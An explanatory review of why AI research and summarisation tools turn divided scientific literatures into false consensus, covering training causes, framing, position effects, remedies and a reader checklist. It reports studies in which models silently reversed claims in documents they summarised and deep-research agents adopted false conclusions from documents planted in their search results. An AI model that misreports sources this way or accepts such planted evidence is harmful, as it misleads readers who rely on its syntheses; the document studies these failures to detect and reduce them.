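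The result also depends on the wording and on chance. When McGill OSS asked about the "benefits" of cupping, a traditional therapy that applies suction to the skin, Consensus gave a favourable account. When asked about the "scientific consensus" on cupping, it used different papers and reported a lack of high-quality evidence. The Montreal librarian Amy Bergeron asked about the outcomes of using pedicled flaps, pieces of tissue that stay attached to their original blood supply, to rebuild the mouth after cancer treatment. The quick mode's answer was that pedicled flaps had more complications than free flaps, which surgeons detach and connect to new blood vessels, but the paid mode's answer was that they had fewer. When McGill OSS later repeated her question, the two modes agreed.

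## Why do models turn a divided literature into a consensus?

A one-sided search can produce a false consensus on its own, but models also understate conflicts between studies they have already read. This understatement has six possible causes, which lie in how developers train a model or in how the model handles text. Most of the relevant experiments use single documents, factual questions or games, so a cause can be well established in those settings but unproven for literature syntheses.

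Some of the causes arise in particular stages of training. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers. Next, in preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers where a person or another model preferred one over the other. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

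### Repetition in the training text

Suppose a thousand web pages report that a treatment works, all based on one early trial, and thirty pages report later trials that found no benefit. A model trained on these pages might treat the favourable claim as better established because it appears far more often. Its account of the literature would then reflect how often each claim is repeated instead of the number or quality of the studies behind it.

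*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a simple fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it. But a model can recall a claim without treating it as something scientists agree on.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied how models pick up doubt as well as facts. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million text games, so they knew exactly what the models had read. In one game, a player has a locked chest and a key that usually works. If the key fails, it may have jammed, or the lock may have changed, in which case only a hammer will open the chest. The scripted player in the training games switched to the hammer exactly as often as Bayes' rule says the lock has changed. For a lock that changes in 5% of games, the probability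 after $k$ failures is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

where 0.2 is the chance that a working key jams. This gives 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The trained models put 22% and 56% on the hammer, so they had learned the doubt in their training text almost perfectly.

By analogy, a base model trained on equal amounts of text from both sides of a dispute should express the two views about equally often. Repetition could still create a false consensus if the text is lopsided, as in the thousand-page example. A tool that always gives its most likely answer would also give the same verdict every time, even if that answer had only a 57% probability.

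A model could also favour the side that words its conclusion more uniformly. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that when half of the training text gives one answer and the other half is spread evenly over $N$ rival answers, each rival gets a probability of $0.5/N$. Supporters of a treatment may all write that it works, while critics write that it fails in women, or fades after six months, or does no better than exercise. The favourable sentence would then be the most likely even if the two sides had written equal amounts.

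None of these experiments varied how often a claim appeared and then asked for a synthesis. The effect of repetition on recall is well supported, but its effect on perceived agreement is only plausible.

### Compression

A 200-word synthesis of ten studies has about 20 words for each. The result most studies share is the obvious thing to keep, while a dissenting trial or a qualifier such as "only in patients under forty" takes up space and may look minor. If compression causes false consensus, shorter syntheses should contain more of it, and minority findings should disappear first.

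The overgeneralised summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee collected fit this account, but each covered a single text, so they could not show what happens to a minority of studies. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured changes in tone in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* They had four older models, including GPT-3.5, summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model labelled each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the label changed in 21.86% of cases.

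Of those 22 percentage points, about 14 are changes from positive or negative to neutral, 6.6 are changes from neutral to positive or negative, and only 1.5 are reversals. The summaries therefore removed an opinion about twice as often as they added one. This is evidence that summarising changes the tone of a text, but not that it tends to make conclusions firmer.

Some of the changes may come from the labelling. A peer reviewer of the paper, whose comments appear with the version titled *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), objected that many texts mix praise and criticism but each text could get only one label. In response to another reviewer, Alessa and colleagues added results for two newer models. The label changed in 46% of the news summaries by Qwen3-4B and 42% of those by Gemma 3 27B, compared with 22% to 26% for the older models.

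Compression remains a plausible cause, but it hasn't been tested directly. An easy test would be to give a model the same ten studies with different word limits and count how many of the dissenting findings appear in the synthesis at each length.

### Rewards for confident answers

Many tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and "I don't know" scores none, so guessing is the better strategy however small $p$ is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers who optimise for such tests train models to bluff. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. The argument also covers models with search, because guessing is still the better strategy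 when the search finds nothing conclusive.

Kalai and colleagues' argument applies less well to a disputed literature. "The trials disagree" is a substantive answer and would earn credit on a test that had it in the answer key. The argument therefore explains why a model might guess when it lacks information about what the studies found, but not why it would omit a disagreement it has detected. That would take a grader who prefers a clear verdict, as some human raters may. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which human raters often preferred confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

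Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested how reinforcement learning changes the uncertainty a model has learned by rewarding their models for clearing the obstacles within a step limit. The best policy is to switch to the hammer once the chance that the lock has changed exceeds about 44%. Reinforcement learning lowered the weight on the hammer from 22% to 10% after one failure and raised it from 56% to 77% after two. The models moved away from the true probabilities because they were rewarded for good choices rather than accurate beliefs. Similarly, a grader who accepted only verdicts could train a model to state a firm conclusion when the evidence only slightly favors it.

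The same study suggests why this would be hard to undo. When the training games rarely showed the switch to the hammer, reinforcement learning made it rarer still, because the models almost never tried it and so were almost never rewarded for it. To have even odds of learning the switch, a run needed about 35 groups of attempts at the same problem in which at least one attempt switched and won. If a base model seldom writes a careful account of a conflict, rewarding such accounts may have little effect until the model produces enough of them.

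*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about summaries. It used 940 pairs of short, nearly identical documents. Each document presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one made a claim the model would accept and the other contradicted it. The models only had to summarise what the document claimed, and they could add a separate disclaimer without penalty. The difference in how often a model summarised the two kinds of document faithfully shows how much its own beliefs affect its summaries.

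| Model | Gap after fine-tuning on examples | Gap after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

On safety-related topics, Tulu-3 70B reversed the document's claim without telling the reader in 6.2% of its summaries before preference training and 46.9% after. Hedging rose slightly in Zahraei and colleagues' figures, from 2.3% to 4.9%, although they write that the training removed the hedges that would have made the reversals visible.

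They also rebuilt the preference pairs so that the faithful summary of an unwelcome claim was the preferred one, and reran only that stage of training. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, which is good evidence that the choice of preferred answers causes part of the problem. Removing the safety data instead reduced the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, so safety training alone does not explain it.

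However, the gap nearly vanished on political, moral and frontier-science topics, where the models had no firm belief. This mechanism could suppress a study that contradicts a model's firm belief, but it poorly explains false consensus on questions left open in the model's training text. Most of the unwelcome claims were also false or harmful, and a model might treat a respectable minority study differently. When the team used 328 real posts containing health misinformation, silent reversals almost disappeared and the models mostly softened the claims.

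Other evidence on preference training is mixed. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) found that training on human preferences sometimes made summaries less factual, while training on factuality scores improved them. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), changing the preference dataset moved the rate of confident errors on factual questions only from 7.3% to 7.7%. Preference training can change how faithfully a model reports a single document, but whether it makes a model claim that conflicting studies agree is still untested.

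### The framing of the question

Someone who asks "Why does this treatment work?" has already suggested that it does. Models tend to go along with such suggestions, a habit known as sycophancy. Preference training is one likely source, because human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises this finding about raters, which comes from Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. If framing causes false consensus, a model given the same studies should reach different conclusions when the question is reworded.

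*PseudoBench* (2026) tested an extreme version. Seven research agents, running on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7, each received 200 pseudoscientific claims with supposed evidence, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine. They were told to carry out a research project and write a paper supporting each claim. The agents explicitly refused at most 4% of the tasks and averaged between 3.5 and 14 minutes per paper. The highest "resistance" score was 27.4%.

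That score is 100 minus the average of three ratings: how well the paper is written, how closely it follows the claim, and how persuasive it is. It is therefore not the share of claims that an agent resisted. An agent that wrote an excellent refutation, with ratings of 90, 0 and 0, would have a resistance of only 70%.

In a follow-up test of framing, the team gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the same claims with a neutral prompt. Its average rating for following the claim fell from 77.6 to 42.5, and for persuasiveness from 74.2 to 19.7. The share of papers that thoroughly rejected or undercut the claim rose from 7.0% to 48.5%. The team counts the remaining 51.5% as supporting pseudoscience, but this group includes every paper that scored at least 2 out of 5 for preserving the claim, so some may have weakened it considerably.

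So the framing of a request can transform the report. But an agent that argues for a claim because the user told it to is following instructions, not adopting an opinion the user merely hinted at. Xiao and Yu's search experiments come closer to showing sycophancy. A user's tentative guess misled GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5, so this failure is not inevitable in current models.

Framing cannot be the whole cause, either. The questions in SciConBench did not favour an answer, yet agents still overstated uncertain findings.

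### Trust in evidence that looks relevant

A model may be good at finding text that answers a question but bad at judging whether the study behind it is reliable. In 2024, Alexander Wan and colleagues tested models of the time on web pages that gave conflicting answers to a question. A page's relevance to the question had the most influence on the models' answers, while signs of reliability that people look for, such as scientific references, had little.

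Later experiments have tested how much implausible evidence a model will accept. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took 203 MedEvidence questions with clear answers and replaced the treatment in both the question and the trial reports with something absurd or dangerous. A trial of a way to get more patients onto HIV drugs might report results for a "ladder" instead. Other replacements included mustard gas, bowling balls and made-up words.

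Without the trial reports, the nine models often answered "uncertain" about the fake treatments. With the reports, they gave much the same answers as they had for the real ones. Even when prompted to be sceptical, each model answered "uncertain" on average less than 13 percentage points more often for the fake treatments than for the real ones. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the internal representation of the word "toaster" came to resemble that of a medical treatment after about six mentions.

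The questions began with words such as "Given these studies", so a model that reported what the studies found was arguably following instructions. The result is worrying mainly because the models rarely added a warning.

It also seems to conflict with the finding by Zahraei and colleagues that models rewrite documents that contradict their stored beliefs. The two results are compatible if models usually follow a document and override it only when it contradicts a strong belief. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the largest gap in the main summarising test, faithfully reported two thirds of the claims that contradicted its beliefs. A model may have a strong belief that a common health myth is false but no belief about whether ladders help patients start HIV treatment.

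Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. The agents could search for contrary evidence. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers wrote documents supporting a false conclusion and added them to the search results. No report adopted the false conclusion without the planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did when one was planted.

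Adding more planted documents made little difference, and the average success rate peaked at 61.0% with three. An agent that counted sources would have responded more strongly. The documents' style and stated source mattered more. Documents written like scientific papers succeeded 61.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those written like social media posts. Attributing a document to a highly authoritative institution instead of an obscure one raised the rate from 46.2% to 61.0%. The agents therefore responded to signs of reliability, but these signs are easy to fake.

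Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five search-equipped models rejected as false when asked to verify them. Those five included all three models that powered the agents. The agents therefore adopted claims that their own models could refute, at least partly because they did not check them.

WebThinker adopted 55.0% of the false conclusions, compared with 67.0% for DeerFlow. Zhu and colleagues suggest that WebThinker adopted fewer because it condenses what it reads and redrafts its report in sections, which gives a planted claim more chances to drop out. If they are right, the same process could also remove a lone study that is correct.

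These experiments show that models often accept evidence that looks like research without checking it, but not how a model weighs a strong study against a weak one, because the search results mostly contained no direct rebuttal of the planted claims. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that more medical knowledge would not be enough. MedGemma, a version of Gemma trained on medical text, identified the type of conflict 7.4 percentage points more often than the original Gemma but still did worse overall than a general model a third of its size.

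### Position in the input

If a model gives more weight to what it reads first, the order of the studies could determine which side its synthesis presents as settled. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested this with 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. They gave six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters both pages in each order.

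| Pages supplied | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% |

Reversing the order of the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of each model's answers. Adding the contradictory page to the correct one lowered the models' average confidence by only 5 to 6 percentage points. Adding the correct page above the incorrect one made four of the six models more confident. Their confidence seemed to depend more on which page dominated than on whether the pages disagreed.

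The models could only answer "yes" or "no", so they could not report the conflict. The effect also varied widely. Putting the incorrect page first lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B, the newest model in the test. In Xiao and Yu's tests of more recent models, order rarely mattered unless the models had to search for the evidence.

Evidence from summaries is weaker. Alessa and colleagues counted a summary as biased towards the start if its text was noticeably more similar to the first third of the original than to the middle third. This happened in 5.94% of summaries by the older models, and in 13% to 24% of those by Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B. But an interview often introduces its main subject at the start, so this measure may count a good summary as biased.

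In a long research run, evidence that an agent sees late can influence the report more than evidence it sees early. Zhu and colleagues found that agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they saw the planted documents before starting their research, and in 85.5% when they saw them just before writing. The documents' rank in the search results hardly mattered. An agent that sees a claim just before writing has little time to find evidence against it.

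Position can therefore bias a model's conclusion. This effect is well established for small models and for agents that search, but it is a doubtful explanation for false consensus in current models that receive all the studies together.

### Which causes could also produce hedging?

Most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested declined to choose a side on conflicts that the abstracts did not resolve. A cause that only makes models more confident cannot explain this. Position cannot explain it either, because it could lead a model to favour one side but not to withhold a conclusion.

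Rewards could explain both failures if raters want different things in different situations. Raters who like a firm answer to an everyday question may also like a balanced answer to a medical controversy. In the chest game, reinforcement learning made the models bolder or more cautious depending on which was rewarded. A habit learned this way could carry over to situations where it doesn't fit. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made the switch to the hammer rare, most runs learned the switch for all nine of the game's test rules or for none.

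But general caution does not fully explain the hedging. Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B both hedged on more than 70% of the unresolved conflicts, yet they gave an acceptable answer in only 53% to 56% of cases where the abstracts did not address the question at all. A model trained simply to be careful should have been at least as careful when it had no evidence.

The training text is another possible source. Scientific papers often report mixed findings, and a base model that learns the doubt in its training text would also learn the phrase "the evidence is mixed". Compression might favour the phrase too, because it is the shortest true description of a split. Framing could contribute when prompts ask for contrary findings, but the prompts that Zhang and colleagues used produced firm answers when the conflict was only apparent.

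Models' poor judgment of study quality may explain more of this problem than any other cause. A model that takes each study at face value will be confident when all the studies it sees point the same way, even if they are weak. When it sees two that conflict, it has no basis for choosing, so it reports both. This would also explain why the strongest models, when they did choose a side, matched the reference only about half the time. It doesn't explain why models so often attributed real conflicts to differences between the studies' conditions, so there is probably at least one other cause.

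### An experiment that would separate the causes

The possible causes would produce different results from the same set of studies. To tell them apart, researchers could write sets of realistic trial reports about invented treatments, with a known split in their findings and a known difference in quality, and change one thing at a time.

| What to change | Cause it tests | Result that would support the cause |
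|---|---|---|
| Invented treatments or real ones | Repetition in training text | False consensus is more common with real treatments |
| Word limit | Compression | Dissenting studies disappear as the limit falls |
| Stage of training | Rewards | False consensus rises after preference training |
| Neutral or leading question | Framing | The conclusion follows the question |
| Which side has the large, well-run trial | Poor judgment of quality | The conclusion stays the same when the trial changes sides |
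| Order of the reports | Position | The conclusion follows the first or last report |

Researchers can compare training stages because the developers of Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 have released models from several stages. A base model may not follow an instruction to write a synthesis, so Zahraei and colleagues instead measured which summaries OLMo-3 7B favoured at each stage, using a fixed set of faithful and unfaithful ones. On safety topics, the model's preference for faithful summaries dropped sharply at preference training. On other topics, it barely dropped and ended higher than in the base model.

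Researchers could have each version of the model score three conclusions about the same disputed studies: one that claims agreement, one that reports the conflict and identifies the stronger evidence, and one that reports the conflict but takes no side. If preference training raises the score of the first conclusion, it pushes models towards manufactured consensus. If it raises the score of the third, it teaches them to hedge. Researchers could then repeat preference training with pairs that favour the second conclusion and check whether both errors become less common.

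## What reduces these errors, and how can a reader check a synthesis?

Only developers can change a model's training, but anyone who builds a research tool can change how it searches, what it records and how it writes. Readers can also check the finished text. Researchers have tested remedies at each of these stages, and several help, but most of the tests did not measure whether a synthesis represents a divided literature fairly.

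### Searching for the other side

The choice of papers can change the slant of a review. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) had one model write two reviews from different selections of the same 280 papers on food systems. The model wrote a mainstream, politically neutral review from the papers it had selected itself, and a critical one that stressed power relations from the researchers' selection. The two selections overlapped by only 20%, and nobody had asked for either slant.

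One remedy is to search for the opposite finding. Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, built a fact-checking system in which a model writes a negated version of each claim. The system searches Wikipedia, PubMed and Google for both versions, and a language model judges the claim from the results. On a set of biomedical claims, also searching PubMed for the negated version raised the accuracy of all five models tested, but only by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points. With other sources and datasets, accuracy sometimes fell. The largest reported drop, 20 points for one model using Wikipedia, is probably a copying error, because the same four scores appear in the row for another dataset.

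Better queries might help more. In one example, the claim is that a vitamin B12 deficiency raises the level of a substance in the blood, and the "negated" version is that a surplus lowers it. Someone looking for counterevidence would search for studies in which a deficiency made no difference. The system also ranked its results by similarity to the original claim, which could push contrary sentences down the list.

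Another approach is to have the agent consider several answers before choosing one. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that research agents often pick one of several plausible directions too early and then keep reinforcing it. Their system, HypoSearch, proposes rival hypotheses, searches for evidence on each in a separate branch, and compares the branches before choosing. For the back-pain treatment, the hypotheses might be that it helps, does nothing or does harm, so the agent would look for studies supporting each one. HypoSearch raised the score of Qwen3.5-122B on one search benchmark from 46.7 to 60.0, with fewer tool calls than five independent searches. The benchmark measures whether the agent finds the right answer, so a more balanced set of studies is a plausible side effect that this result doesn't test.

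*DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) adds a ledger that links each of an agent's claims to the evidence for and against it. Before the agent accepts an interim conclusion, the system estimates how hard the conclusion would be to undo and blocks it if the risk is too high. If later evidence overturns an accepted conclusion, the system withdraws it along with the plans and draft passages that depend on it.

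When GPT-4o ran the agent, later evidence overturned about 34% of accepted conclusions without the ledger and 14% with it, averaged over three kinds of starting belief. The reports also covered more of the benchmarks' expected findings, but the gain averaged only 3.6 points across four models, and even GPT-5.4 covered at most about 40%. DeepRewind never lets the agent accept a contested claim. That should prevent some manufactured consensus, but it might also stop an agent from accepting the result of one strong trial when several weak ones contradict it.

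A tool could instead correct for a skewed search afterwards, as CESS does in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, but only if it has a complete list of the candidate documents.

### Recording each study's position before writing

A tool is less likely to omit a dissenting study if it records what each study found before it starts drafting. *ScholarStack* (2026) describes a system that labels each piece of evidence behind a synthesis as supporting, opposing or limiting. The system records conflicting findings as a disagreement only if the studies asked the same question under comparable conditions. Nobody seems to have measured whether such labels alone make a synthesis more balanced.

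Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026), in *Reading Between the Citations*, tested a related idea, the typed claim network. A model went through 127 papers on labelling objects in 3D scans, recorded each point one paper made about another, and labelled it as critique, adoption, benchmark comparison or neutral. This produced 8,260 claims. On 150 passages, the model's labels agreed well with the first author's, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.90.

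A model then wrote reports on how researchers had received each of ten papers, using either the recorded claims or ordinary retrieved passages. An LLM judge compared the reports in three runs. For the amount of information they contained, the reports based on claims won 23 comparisons, lost 3 and tied 4. For balance and fairness, they won 10, lost 5 and tied 15, a lead that could easily be due to chance. The network did not clearly improve answers to questions either. In a comparison on six papers, GraphRAG, which summarises groups of related topics across a whole collection, drew on more diverse sources every time but cost about 20 times as much.

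The network's labels describe citation intent, so readers can use it to find a paper's critics but not the trials that found harm. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, came closer to recording which explanations the evidence supports. They studied high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance at unusually high temperatures for reasons physicists still dispute. They took the most cited 10% of papers from each year, about 18,000 in total, and had a model score each paper's support for nine rival explanations from 0 to 5. The 5,446 papers that scored above zero for any explanation supported 1.79 on average. A record like this keeps minority explanations visible, whereas a one-paragraph summary might mention only the leading one.

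The scores changed little when the team reworded the prompt and somewhat more when it switched models. But this test used 50 papers drawn at random from a collection in which about 70% score zero on everything, so perhaps only 15 had any support to measure. The test also doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because they could be wrong in the same way each time.

Adding up the scores raises another problem. In one analysis, Cheng and colleagues replaced each paper's score $O_i$ with

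$$O_i^* = Z \, O_i \, C_i \, \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} e^{-0.05\,(2026 - t_j)}$$

where $C_i$ is the paper's citation count, $N_i$ is the number of research techniques it uses, $t_j$ is the year in which technique $j$ was introduced, and $Z$ is a constant that sets the scale. A paper with 1,000 citations therefore counts 20 times as much as an otherwise identical one with 50. The weighting changed which explanations appeared to have the most support for some materials, so the apparent consensus depends partly on a formula that favours famous papers. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell supportive citations from critical ones or settle the debate. They did not use the scores to write syntheses, so any effect on manufactured consensus is unmeasured.

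### Telling the model to report conflict

General appeals for balance do little to reduce these errors. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits answers into separate claims and labels whether each supplied document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. In the ten-study example, "The treatment relieves back pain" would be conflicted, but "Some studies find relief and others do not" would not be, because every study supports part of it.

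The team tested three models on 100 contentious questions. With an ordinary prompt, 51.3% of GPT-5.4-Mini's claims were conflicted. The share was 50.4% when the prompt asked the model to be cautious and consider all perspectives, and 50.2% with a more forceful version of that prompt. Qwen3-32B did worse with the forceful version, rising from 53.9% with the ordinary prompt to 55.8%.

A specific instruction works better. In *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025), models given no guidance conveyed between 37.8% and 67.8% of the conflicts among their sources. Telling them to look for conflicting answers raised that share in all eight models, by 7.5 to 27.6 percentage points. The two tests measure different things, because an answer can mention a conflict once and still contain one-sided claims elsewhere. Even so, users have more reason to ask a tool to list the studies that contradict its conclusion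 than to ask it to be balanced.

Telling a model why its sources disagree also helps. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that this improved results by about 24 points in an earlier experiment by Cattan and colleagues. But the reason is hard to identify, and the best model in that experiment got the type of conflict right only 65.3% of the time. Khatri and Kapoor tried 11 fast classifiers that choose from fixed options instead of writing text. With labels from ten of them, the final answers were as good as with an LLM's labels, so this step can take less compute, though it is still error-prone.

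Other instructions have worked less well. A prompt that included an instruction to grade certainty made the best-performing model on MedEvidence less accurate. In the Spanish plume test, the prompt banned unsupported claims of consensus, but they still appeared.

### Checking claims against the wider literature

Checking a sentence against its citation shows only whether the cited paper supports it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from support by the wider literature. It counts a sentence as supported only if sources back every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. If an equally credible trial found that a drug didn't work, "the drug works" would fail this test, but "one trial found that the drug works" could still pass.

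One claim they examined was that ADHD drugs do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The study supplied with the claim supports it, but their checking agent rejected it because newer studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Those studies also counted milder conditions such as high blood pressure, so they may not contradict the claim about serious events. Searching beyond the cited source found important evidence, but someone still had to judge whether it conflicted with the claim.

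Huang and colleagues also tested how well specialists check claims in reports. They recruited PhD students who had published in their fields, which included public health and control theory. Each student wrote research questions, received reports from deep research agents, and chose the three they felt most confident about checking. The test set has 15 such reports, which implies only five students. The claims to check included 143 with known answers. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of these, for example by dropping a qualifier or reversing cause and effect, and had confirmed that the other 23 were true. The students knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

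Working alone, the specialists classified 87 of the 143 claims correctly, or 60.8%. Answering "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%, so the specialists must have accepted between 33 and 56 of the planted errors.

The specialists then reviewed the same claims three more times. Each time they saw the verdict and reasoning of a new, usually stronger, AI agent and decided whether to change their answer. They did not know how reliable the agents were. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The table shows the results of the first of these audits, with the published percentages converted to numbers of claims.

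| Specialist working alone | Agent | Claims | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted most of the agent's good corrections and resisted most of its bad ones. With the agent's help, they did better than the agent alone, which was right on 104 claims (73%). No comparison group rechecked the claims without an agent, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. But the specialists fixed none of the 16 claims that they and the agent had both initially got wrong, which suggests that a second look did not help much on the hardest claims.

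A specialist who checks a report alone can therefore miss a large share of its errors while feeling confident. Specialists should also see an independent verdict with its evidence, preferably from a system that is unlikely to make the same mistakes. Their expertise also has to match the topic closely. In a pilot, people checking reports just outside their own specialty were slower and made more errors, even when both topics concerned language models. A hard claim can take hours to check, and building the full set of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert work. An expert who has only an afternoon should check the few claims that support the main conclusion.

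Each planted error in the study was in a single sentence, so the results do not show whether specialists would notice that a report had left out half the studies.

The team's checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, searches for relevant papers, reads them in full and generates follow-up questions about details. Running on GPT-4.1, it matched the reference labels on 83.4% of 621 claims, compared with 69.1% for the best competing system. The comparison is biased towards DeepFact-Eval, because the specialists had settled those labels after reading its verdicts. The agent cost $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking ten claims at a time reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3%. An agent like this could reject "studies consistently show benefit", but it checks only the claims in a synthesis, so it would not flag a study that the synthesis simply omits.

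### A procedure for readers

Lahlou and colleagues point out that users can correct most faults in an AI-written review, but only if they know the field well enough to notice them. The six steps below rely less on prior knowledge. Nobody seems to have tested them as a set, but each targets a known fault. In the back-pain example, five studies found benefit, three found no effect and two found harm. The synthesis states that "studies consistently show benefit" and cites three of the studies that found benefit.

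1. Find the sentences that assert agreement. Look for words such as "consistently", "well established" and "most studies", and for conclusions with no citation. Include sentences that explain a disagreement away, such as "results depend on the dose". This step picks out the false sentence in the example. It would miss a synthesis that only reported "three studies found benefit", which is true but leaves readers to infer that the others agree.

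2. Open their sources. Check that each paper exists, addresses the same question and found what the sentence reports, in the same kind of patients and over the same period. This catches an invented eleventh trial, a no-effect study cited as evidence of benefit, and a six-week result presented as lasting relief. It also exposes the made-up explanation about doses, since nothing in the ten studies supports it. It misses the one-sided selection, because all three favourable studies pass.

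3. Search for the opposite finding. Use a scholarly database and combine the treatment's name with terms such as "no effect" or "adverse events". One well-run study that found no benefit is enough to disprove "consistently". This step cannot show how divided the literature is, because the same search would find the same five dissenting studies if there were 95 favourable ones. A reader who stopped here could mistake a nearly settled question for an open one.

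4. Compare the synthesis with a recent systematic review. A good review of this treatment would list all ten studies and lower its certainty rating because of the unexplained disagreement. It would therefore expose both the one-sided selection and the version of the synthesis that cites all ten studies but still claims consistency. Compare the strength of the wording even if the tool cites the review. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), agents that had read the relevant Cochrane review still tended to word its conclusions too strongly. This step misses newer studies, and many questions have no review.

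5. Reverse the question and rerun it. In a new conversation, ask why the treatment fails, and then ask neutrally what trials have found. If the conclusion follows the wording, do not trust either version. A tool that goes along with the user might now cite the studies that found harm or no effect, which reveals the split. Run each wording more than once, because answers also vary by chance. *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (2026) traces most of this variation to the early steps of a search. Rerunning misses any error that every run shares, such as overlooking a study that the tool cannot open.

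6. Count stances. List every study found so far, mark which way its own result points, and compare the cited studies with the whole list. Here the synthesis has three favourable studies and no others, against a true split of five, three and two. Papers that analyse the same data should count once, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) advises. If three of the five favourable papers reported a single trial, the split would be three, three and two. The count catches one-sided selection but misses an overstated conclusion drawn from all ten studies. Like any vote count, it also cannot show which side is right.

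A reader with time for only one of these steps should usually look for a systematic review, because they can use it to check both the synthesis's choice of studies and its conclusion. If there is no review, searching for the opposite finding is the quickest way to catch a false claim that studies "consistently" agree.

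## Do human reviewers do better, and can the errors compound?

Selective citation is much older than language models. In one respect, researchers know more about it in people than in models, because they have compared the studies human authors cited with the studies that existed.

### How one contested claim became accepted fact

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) found 242 papers that discussed one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and mapped the 675 citations behind their statements. Many papers claim that β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also accumulates in these patients' muscle fibres and injures them.

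Four papers reported data supporting the claim. All came from one laboratory, and two of them probably described mostly the same data. Six other papers reported data that weakened or refuted it. In three of those, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the rest, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the ten papers' 214 citations, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each.

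Rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the gap, because two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones. One of those two received no further citations from the laboratory's researchers, although they cited other papers with data on β amyloid 104 times.

Review articles then spread the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains of citations that link one paper to another, and found that 63% of them ran through a single review that reported no data of its own. Path counts exaggerate a well-placed paper's influence, because one new citation to it can add thousands of paths. Even so, the figure for randomly chosen papers was only 2%.

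Authors also stated the claim with more certainty as they repeated it. One paper had suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it to support the unqualified statement that the deposits come first. Three papers cited a study as confirmation even though the study had found none of the protein in three of its five patients.

Greenberg also simulated a network in which every supportive statement cited the critical data available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then ranked among the authorities on the subject. This result follows almost directly from adding the citations, so it illustrates the effect of omitting them but doesn't explain why authors omitted them. The study covered one claim and did not test whether it is true.

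### How much more often do authors cite positive results?

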